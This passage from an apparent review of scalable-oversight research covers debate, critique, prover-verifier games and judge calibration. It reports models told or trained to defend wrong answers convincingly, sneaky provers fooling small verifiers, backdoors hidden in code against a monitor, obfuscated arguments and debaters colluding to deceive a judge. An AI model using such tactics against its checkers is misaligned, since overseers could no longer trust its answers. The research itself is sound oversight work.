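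Mathematics is also a less reliable test. Elasky and colleagues originally left it out because the benchmarks grade only the final answer, and a right answer can rest on an unchecked step. In one pilot debate, the prover assumed without proof that a sequence was the best possible. The critic accepted this and checked only the arithmetic that followed. Because the final answer was right, the critic's approval would have counted as a success on the benchmark.

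Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three pairings that gained on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict after a full debate as after a single critique in 94% to 99% of cases. For Qwen3-4B on code, rebuttals changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, without improving accuracy. In most pairings, a full debate used about twice as many tokens as a single critique.

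The critic also contributes more than extra text or computation. On code, showing the judge two independent consultants instead of one made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by about six points for the smaller one.

A single critique is therefore the better choice for judging one answer from models like these. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, where models could learn to use them better, but these experiments didn't include any debater training.

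### Objections to the metric and the format

Julian Michael, who led the work on *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, raised two objections in a discussion of the results, one of which was that macro-F1 may favour debate. If half of the answers are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them, but only about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so it could score worse even if the judge tells right answers from wrong ones equally well in both formats.

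Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, random judges would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That difference of about one point can't account for the observed gain of 14 points.

They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is $t - f$ and is zero for any judge that guesses at random, however often it accepts. J also determines the sign of the acceptance gap. It improved significantly in the same five combinations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, rises by half as much as J.

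| Prover and critic, judge | Task | Change in accuracy, points | Change in balanced accuracy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +10.8 | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +10.9 | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.6 | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +2.5 | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
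| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | +5.0 | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.3 | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +1.5 | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |

This answers the objection. The gains over consultancy are real, although in plain accuracy some are much smaller than the macro-F1 figures suggest.

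Michael also objected that the setup is not adversarial. He called it a "scaffolded grader" and argued that research on overseeing more capable models should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accept the description and plan to train models in both cooperative and zero-sum versions. The results therefore show that a second opinion from a strong model can help when neither model is trying to mislead the judge, but they don't test Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

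### Letting the stronger models settle the question

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and remove the competition between the models. Two strong models, called consultants, answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, identifies where they conflict, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge then gives the final answer. In the debate used for comparison, both consultants must defend their original answers throughout.

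The study uses 620 questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In "separate advice", each consultant makes its case without seeing the other's.

| Consultants | Benchmark | Better consultant alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
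|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPQA | 60 | 57 | 57 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | SuperGPQA | 69 | 64 | 60 | 65 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | HLE | 64 | 57 | 40 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 65 | 56 | 58 | 76 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | SuperGPQA | 68 | 55 | 44 | 66 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | HLE | 61 | 53 | 37 | 61 |

Overall, disagreement resolution reached 62.1% and debate 49.2%, but always trusting the better consultant would have reached 64.6%. That rule needs no discussion or judge, though it does need some questions with known answers to identify the better consultant. Discussion clearly beat it only on GPQA.

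The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. It accepted right and wrong agreements alike, so its verdict was almost no help in deciding which agreements to trust. On HLE, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 converged on the wrong answer more often than the right one.

Jiang and colleagues report that the cooperative format helped the weakest judges most, beating debate by 6.3 points for them but trailing it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for stronger judges. These figures come from only one pair of consultants and three judges. The judges were ranked separately on each benchmark, so the weakest judge is not always the same model. On GPQA, for example, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B scored 24.6% and 26.2% alone, which is hardly a meaningful difference in ability.

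This is compatible with the finding that the weakest judges gained nothing from a critic, because the two studies use different comparisons. Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, while Jiang and colleagues compare cooperation with a debate in which the judge has to choose between two fixed answers. Gemma-3-4B chose correctly in only 41% to 52% of debates, which is about chance or worse. The cooperative format helped by removing that choice. A stronger judge can benefit from a debate, so it has less to gain from deferring to the consultants and more to lose when they agree on a wrong answer.

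The results are therefore compatible, and in both studies most of the reliability comes from the stronger models. However, cooperation has a drawback that the second study can't measure, because it excluded every question on which both consultants started with a wrong answer, and agreement is most misleading on those questions. The critic experiments included such questions. On the original code and puzzle tasks, the answers that prover and critic agreed on were right 91% of the time for Qwen3.5-122B but only 74% for Opus 4.6.

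## Can the confidence a judge states after a debate be trusted?

If judges stated accurate probabilities, a user could choose a confidence cutoff to suit the stakes. The evidence that they do is stronger for human judges than for models, and most of it comes from questions that a judge could answer by reading the right passage.

### Two ways to score stated confidence

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability $p_i$ that its chosen answer is right and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

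$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The expected calibration error groups judgements by stated confidence and averages the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The calibration error for research-level proofs also groups judgements this way, but takes the root mean square of the differences.

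Suppose three judges each choose the right answer 70% of the time.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% every time | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| C | 90% on half the questions (90% right), 50% on the rest (50% right) | 0 | 0.17 |

A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only C's confidence helps a user identify which answers to trust. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score reflects this difference.

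### Judges who could check quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human judges stated probabilities throughout each debate about a science-fiction story they had not read. The experimenters ranked the judges by a logarithmic score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. A judge who gave the right answer 50% lost 1 point, while one who gave it 5% lost 4.3. Under this rule, judges score best on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

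The calibration error of the final judgements was 0.11 in 154 debates between people and 0.17 in 96 consultancies with a human consultant. Part of each figure is noise, because even a perfectly calibrated judge who spread their judgements evenly over five groups between 50% and 100% would show an error of about 0.06 in 154 judgements and 0.07 in 96 by chance. With GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, the error was 0.16 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies, so debate's advantage was much smaller.

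Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every format. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time, compared with 84% overall.

Overconfidence lowered judges' scores more in the human consultancies. Judges chose the right answer 74% of the time but lost an average of 1.24 points. A small penalty for each extra round accounts for at most about 0.2 of that loss. They would have scored slightly better by saying 50% to every question, because their confident mistakes lowered their scores more than their correct answers raised them.

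Khan and colleagues found a more useful signal on the same kind of question. Their 21 human judges made 953 judgements across four formats, two of debate and two of consultancy. In debates that judges read without taking part, discarding judgements below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Judges were right 88% of the time overall, which implies that about 77% of the discarded judgements were also right. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every cutoff, and debate judges were generally underconfident.

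Khan and colleagues let judges state at most 95% confidence, which limits how overconfident anyone can be and may explain part of the difference between the two studies. They also selected 21 of 30 recruits based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. But their judges received no feedback after the initial training, whereas judges in the earlier study learned the correct answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence for settings where nobody can tell judges afterwards whether they were right.

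In both studies, judges could tell which quotations were genuine, so a debater could pick a misleading passage but could not invent one. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with this kind of verified evidence. They say that without it, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story.

### Judges who had to take the evidence on trust

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had GPT-4o debate 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether talking can launch droplets that stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. GPT-4o could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not open any of them. About half of the judges held mainstream views, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

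After 448 debates, the judges' Brier score was 0.231, and after 448 consultancies it was 0.335. Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially above 80% confidence. Debate did clearly better than consultancy, but its score was only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%, and consultancy's was much worse. The judges were right in 70.1% of the debates, so putting 70% on every verdict would have scored 0.21. Their stated confidence was therefore less useful as a probability than their average accuracy, which can only be measured on questions with known answers.

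Some judges may not have treated the scale as a probability. With only two options, a judge's confidence in the one they choose should be at least 50%, yet one group in the study reported initial confidence between 0% and 40%. After a debate, this group was right 77% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had started at 70% or more. Better instructions might have produced more useful confidence ratings.

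The comparison is also somewhat biased towards debate, because the experimenters picked the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges, partly for their thoughtful engagement. Accuracy before the sessions was similar, though, at 63% for debate and 61% for consultancy. After debates, confidence moved towards the truth by about 15 points on average among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. After consultancies, it moved 7 points towards the truth among sceptics, a change that could be chance, and 13 points away from it among people with mainstream views.

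Both consultancy and debate raised confidence even in wrong answers. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points after a consultancy and by 10 after a debate, which adds an opponent.

### Token probabilities in a debate

Instead of asking a language model for a percentage, we can look at the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. These probabilities may show how sure it is. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) proposes to test whether they track the quality of reasoning and the correctness of answers in essay scoring, mathematics and factual questions. So far it reports results only for essay scoring, and those results cover quality but not correctness.

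In one experiment, one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores for an essay and a second copy challenged the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated both copies' reasoning. Higher token probabilities were associated with better ratings, but the rank correlation was only 0.35 for the first copy and 0.20 for the challenger.

Token probabilities were better at detecting severe failures, such as invented evidence. Given one argument with such a failure and one without, they would identify the flawed one about 80% of the time for the first copy and 63% for the challenger, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal was weaker for the challenger, whose objections a weak judge may depend on most.

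For all these figures, Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest result for each measure. A summary chosen in advance would probably do worse on new essays. The figures also measure how predictable the debaters' words were rather than a judge's confidence in a verdict, so they don't show whether token probabilities can identify right answers after a debate.

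### Do model judges stand by their verdicts?

Another way to test a model judge's confidence is to challenge its verdict and see whether the judge changes it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models this way, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks included deciding whether a response was safe and whether an AI had written a text.

The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments. They changed 25% to 71% under scripted pushback, and 62% to 91% against another model that adapted its arguments to the conversation.

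The 25–71% range matches the lowest and highest task averages across all nine models, not the rates of the steadiest and least steady models. Those averages are for yes/no verdicts under one kind of pressure, a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Expressions of mild doubt changed 10% to 45% of verdicts, depending on the task. The researchers selected items on which judges were likely to be unsure, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary items.

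Models also differed a lot in how often they changed their verdicts. At the first scripted challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 7%. Asking the same question repeatedly would not have revealed which models were vulnerable to pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent under repetition, changing 2% of its verdicts, but changed 44% under sustained pressure. The best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would change was how strongly the different models initially agreed.

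On balance, the changes made the verdicts less accurate, although a judge would have some reason to reconsider if three reviewers really did disagree. We would expect some of this loss from any judge that is usually right. A judge that is right on 80% of yes/no questions and changes its verdicts at random loses four right verdicts for every wrong one it corrects. Even so, pressing a judge until it changes its mind is a poor way to find its errors.

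In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, choose the better of two chatbot responses to each of 100 prompts and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts when a challenge favoured the response they had not chosen. Their stated confidence was uniformly high, even for verdicts that were easy to overturn, so it could not be used to identify those verdicts.

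In a second test, the challenge favoured one response regardless of which the judge had chosen. The judges changed 19% of their verdicts, but with no net movement towards the favoured response. They seem to have reacted to being challenged more than to the argument. The judges were older models, and choosing between chatbot responses is partly a matter of taste, so the result may not hold for newer judges on questions with one right answer.

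Neither study of pushback involved a debate. A prover-verifier dialogue is somewhat closer to these tests than a debate is, because the prover answers the verifier's challenges. Even there, a verdict that changes easily is only indirect evidence about calibration. A direct test would measure how often a model judge is right when it reports 80% confidence after a debate, and none of these three studies of models did that.

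### Questions outside the judge's expertise

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that on some questions both sides' best arguments may be too complex for the judge. The researchers hope that judges would then say they were unsure instead of becoming confident in a wrong answer. They add that this requires good calibration, which the judges in their study lacked at high confidence.

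An experiment without a debate gives some reason to doubt that judges would do this. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants stated a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received the model's suggestions for what to look up.

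Research made the participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so it carried some information about whether an answer was right. But their final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, no better than accepting every answer from the model.

Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model. This is good evidence that the model was right only if their research would probably have exposed an error. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are right and research never casts doubt on a right one. If research exposes half of the wrong answers, finding no contradiction raises the chance that an answer is right from 75% to 86%. If it exposes only one in ten, the chance rises to just 77%. People who don't know the subject can't easily tell how likely their research is to expose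 an error. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An opposing debater could in principle supply the missing contradiction. Recchia and colleagues tried a very short version of this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who chatted with it 69%, and people who also read one argument for each answer 73%. The last group's accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's, so reading both sides gave no clear advantage over trusting the model.

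A longer debate with better debaters might do more. None of these studies tested whether judges stay calibrated when they can't follow a debate, which would require comparing the same judges' stated confidence on debates they can and can't follow. The evidence therefore supports Khan and colleagues' 75% cutoff for debates about stories with verified quotations, but not for questions of law or surgery that the judge doesn't understand.

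## Can a stronger prover get wrong answers past a weak verifier?

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong answers that Sonnet defended honestly. A prover can also argue for an answer it knows to be wrong, either because someone told it to or because training rewarded it for convincing the verifier. An error rate measured with an honest prover may not hold for a dishonest one.

### Provers told to defend a wrong answer

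In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported two stress tests of this kind. In both, they gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend a wrong option. In the second, they also told it that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing. Haiku 4.5 was again the verifier, with its usual instructions and no warning.

| Prover | Wrong answers defended | Accepted unchanged | Rate (95% interval) |
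|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, GPQA Diamond | 47 | 7 | 14.9% (7% to 28%) |
| Told to defend a wrong option | 198 | 12 | 6.1% (4% to 10%) |
| Also told about the smaller verifier | 198 | 18 | 9.1% (6% to 14%) |
| Honest, HLE | 417 | 134 | 32.1% (28% to 37%) |

The extra instructions may not have helped the prover at all, since a difference of six acceptances could easily be chance (p = 0.307).

Honest mistakes probably got through more often than deliberate ones because the two groups contain different questions. Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions that were hard for it, and most of those were probably hard for Haiku too. The stress tests covered all 198 questions, including many on which Haiku could easily see that the defended option was wrong. If deliberate defences also passed 15% of the time on the 47 questions that Sonnet had got wrong, those questions would account for seven acceptances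 in each test. Only 5 of the other 151 defences would then have passed in the first test and 11 in the second. Splitting the stress-test results by whether Sonnet had originally answered correctly would test this explanation. Chance may also play a part, because the rate for honest mistakes is based on only seven acceptances out of 47.

The low rates are therefore weak evidence about harder tasks. On HLE, Haiku accepted almost a third of Sonnet's honest mistakes, and a prover that tried to mislead it there would probably succeed at least as often. Zhang and colleagues ran the stress tests only on GPQA Diamond. They add that two instructions don't cover every strategy a prover might use, so the results can't establish the bound on false passes that their theory needs.

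The reliability of an acceptance also depends on how often the prover defends a right answer. If Haiku accepted 67% of right answers, as it did with the honest Sonnet, and 9% of wrong ones, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) would be 88% with a prover that defended right answers half the time, but only 45% with one that defended them a tenth of the time. In the stress tests, all 30 accepted answers were wrong.

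### Does a larger capability difference favour the prover?

The stress tests used a single pair of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many models play each role in debates and in three other contests between an overseer and an opponent. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the judge has rating $E_J$ and the debaters have rating $E_D$, the judge's expected chance of winning is

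$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_D - E_J)/400}},$$

so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. They then compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, as a rough measure of general capability.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters were about the same as those of less capable models. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on a reading test and a logic test. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, capability made little difference in either role. On most of these tasks, the judge's chances of reaching the right verdict depended on its own capability and not on how much more capable the debaters were.

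Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because debate is adversarial, so a more capable model argues better both for the wrong answer and against it. The result is less reassuring than it sounds because it doesn't apply when a strong prover faces a weak verifier without an opposing debater. It also depends on the debaters opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

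In another of their contests, one model hid a backdoor in a program and another inspected the code, with no opponent to expose the deception. Stronger attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect. The attackers were prompted models from 2025 or earlier, so current models could do better.

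Engels and colleagues also estimate the success of chained oversight, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. When the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, the chain succeeds 51.7% of the time for debate and 9% to 14% of the time for the other three contests. Each figure is the product of the success rates of the steps, so 51.7% is not the judge's accuracy in a single debate. A chain that fails about half the time would still be a poor basis for trusting the final model.

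### Provers trained to convince

Training can push a prover much further than an instruction can, because it strengthens whatever happens to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues showed this in 2024 with their game on grade-school mathematics. Each round had two phases:

1. They trained a small verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
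2. They trained a much larger prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning. The prompt gave it the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and in the sneaky role it earned the most for convincing wrong solutions.

Both models restarted from the same weights in each round, so the verifier improved only because its training examples included more of the sneaky prover's earlier successes.

In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually found wrong solutions that the verifier scored at least as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones, so the score was useless for telling them apart. This is far worse for the verifier than Haiku's 6% to 9%, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

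The verifiers became harder to fool in later rounds. To check this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards. When the verifier had about 1% of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had 0.1%, two of the three attack types kept succeeding until the fourth round. The researchers note that their attacks were far from complete, so a verifier that survived them could still have weaknesses.

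Training became unstable when the verifier had 0.01% of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover of the same size as the verifier can easily predict its mistakes. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

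Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that a small model could check were easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When they trained provers with the game instead, the contractors got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds, and by the end these were as easy to judge as the original model's. The sneaky prover, which was trained to fool the small model, also seemed to get better at fooling people, though the researchers describe this part of the study as a potentially flawed pilot.

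The game also made the helpful prover less accurate than it could have been. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved about 60% of problems, which was more than the original model but less than the 80% solved by a prover trained only for correctness. The "legibility tax" in the title is this loss of accuracy.

Kim and Lee avoid the tax by separating solving from explaining. They train a solver only for accuracy, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. The verifier trains on the output of both translators.

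The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions on 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%, but Kim and Lee point out that it had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the difference. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. Their evidence for this is that sample outputs became shorter and more structured. The translator also has to write up the 43% of answers that are wrong, and the verifier still has to catch those.

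### Does training make a verifier competent on new tasks?

Some evidence suggests that training carries over to new attacks. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers became more robust to attackers whose rewards were not used in training. The contractors' results also suggest that text written for one checker can help another. But all of this evidence comes from grade-school mathematics, and Kim and Lee also trained and tested their models on a single mathematics dataset, so neither study shows that a verifier trained on one subject can judge another.

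There are also reasons to doubt that training would make a weak verifier reliable. The verifier can learn to recognise the style of dishonest solutions instead of their errors, and a prover with a new style would then get past it. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this happened with one of their rewards, under which the helpful and sneaky provers settled into different styles and the verifier learned little about correctness. Training also can't supply facts that the examples don't contain, so a verifier trained on arithmetic won't learn whether a claim about a retrovirus is true. Both methods also need an answer key for training, and there is none for questions that nobody can yet judge.

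### Errors that neither side can locate

In all the failures described so far, a better-informed opponent could in principle have pointed out the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a harder problem from debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

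Suppose an argument for a false claim has 100 steps, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't tell which step contains the error. If the rules require the debater to name a step, a guess will be right one time in a hundred. When the guess is wrong, the debater attacks a sound step and loses, which looks the same to the judge as a failed attack on a correct argument. A stronger critic helps only if it can find the wrong step, and questioning the dishonest debater may not reveal it, because that debater may not know where it is either.

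Requiring the debaters to spell out every step doesn't solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI to follow may become far too long to write out once every step is simple enough for a person.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for this problem. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. Her opponent, Bob, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, not find the error. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

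In the 100-step example, Bob could give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so he can reject the conclusion without disputing any particular step. Alice would have to show that 99% is clearly wrong for some step, and she can't do that if she doesn't know where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth.

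Bob could give the same answer to a correct argument of 100 delicate steps, so the protocol also rejects correct arguments that are not stable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

### A first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* notes that debate's theoretical guarantees of accurate supervision apply only once training has converged, when the debaters already play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether models can learn to play prover-estimator debate. They describe the test as the first end-to-end trial of that method.

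The experiment used questions about long stories. The prover and the estimator both started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. A stronger model judged the last subclaim in each debate. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to these judgements, and the prover trained after every fifth batch to earn more reward.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout, even though it could read the story. An eight-billion-parameter version did no better after 120 rounds of training over four days.

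Guan and Hou think the problems reinforced one another, because incoherent subclaims made the stronger model's judgements noisy, which left the estimator little to learn from and so gave the prover a weak reward signal. They conclude that good incentives don't guarantee that models can learn the strategy those incentives favour, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale.

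Guan and Hou's experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train with such small models. They say the likely causes include the models' size, shallow debates and a lack of training on how to split claims. The experiment did not measure obfuscation, and it never got far enough to test whether an estimator can stop a capable prover from hiding an error.

### Right verdicts with slanted arguments

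Even if a protocol keeps wrong answers out, a dishonest debater can still mislead the judge in other ways. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict is right, but the judge may also come to believe the claim about maintenance, which nobody checked.

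Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a debate in which one side reports a probability at every step of a long computation. A debater can shift each report slightly, in a direction that depends on a hidden fact, without hurting its chances of winning. Each shift must be less than 0.05 percentage points, even in the most favourable case. By a rough calculation, a debater would typically need on the order of a million steps to convey one yes/no fact this way. They also show that letting the opponent challenge a consistent drift over many steps makes larger shifts a losing strategy.

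The proof doesn't cover whether wrong answers are accepted, and no short debate between language models would leak much through this channel. The bridge example is the more practical concern. A judge's acceptance covers only the claim under debate, so a reader of the transcript shouldn't treat the rest of it as verified.

### When a few fact-checks make a judge worse

Letting a weak judge look things up, an obvious safeguard, backfired in an experiment with Llama models. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model debated 106 questions about invented countries, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both had read a page-long description of the country. The judge had not, but it could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement, and that model could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

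| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for the 20-question test, which comes from only 39. The increase for the larger judge is far too big to be due to chance. For the smaller judge, only the rise with two questions is reasonably clear.

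The judges went wrong in different ways. The larger judge was sometimes right without questions but wrong with them. In about 60% of these cases, it asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the answering model called the statement false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the answering model should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no". The judge then counted this answer against the honest debater.

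In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge instead asked about something the dishonest debater had said that was true but irrelevant, and treated the confirmation as support for that debater's answer. A better answering model would not have prevented these mistakes. In an interactive proof, a passed check is evidence only because a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it. The judge's checks gave no such evidence, because a true but irrelevant statement passes whichever answer is right.

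The larger judge's problem looks easier to fix, since a more careful answering model would remove most of it. With 20 questions, that judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but its true error rate could still have been as high as 9%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that even plentiful fact-checking works better than only reading the debate.

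## How can a verifier's competence be tested when correct answers are available?

To test a verifier, one can run the protocol on questions with known answers and count the verifier's mistakes. Assessing a verifier by how sensible its setup looks is risky. Letting one judge check a few facts made that judge's verdicts worse, even though such checks seem helpful.

### A test in four steps

1. Draw questions at random from the task on which people will use the verifier, and check their answer key.
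2. Run the full protocol on them, exactly as it will run in use.
3. Count how many right and how many wrong answers the verifier accepts, overall and in each subject.
4. Calculate the acceptance gap and its interval.

The answer key needs checking because errors in it make correct verdicts look like mistakes. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. Fifteen had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

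Testing the full protocol means using the same prover, prompts, tools and number of attempts as in actual use. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to treat verdicts that the software can't read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes such failures, and the rules for handling them, in its definition of a judge's reliability. If only accepted answers are marked high-confidence, an unreadable verdict should count as not accepted. Testers should adjust the verifier's prompt on separate questions, because the best of ten prompts will look better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones.

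For the gap, suppose the verifier accepted $n_a$ answers, a share $p_a$ of them right, and did not accept $n_o$ answers, a share $p_o$ of them right. An approximate 95% interval is

$$(p_a - p_o) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a} + \frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n_o}}.$$

On GPQA Diamond, 101 of the 108 answers that Haiku accepted from Sonnet were right (94%), compared with 50 of the other 90 initial answers (56%). The difference in accuracy is 38 percentage points, with an interval from about 27 to 49. The formula for this interval is unreliable when either group is small or almost entirely right.

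### How many answers does the test need?

If a verifier rejects 59 independent wrong answers in a row, one can say with 95% confidence that its false-acceptance rate is below 5%. A verifier with a rate of exactly 5% would reject all 59 with probability $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%.

A verifier well under the limit will often fail such a test. If its true rate of accepting wrong answers is 2%, it will accept at least one of 59 about 70% of the time. A larger test can allow a few mistakes and still support the same conclusion.

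| False acceptances allowed | Wrong answers needed | Chance that a verifier with a 2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The tester must choose a row before testing, because starting with 59 answers and adding more until the verifier passes gives less than 95% confidence.

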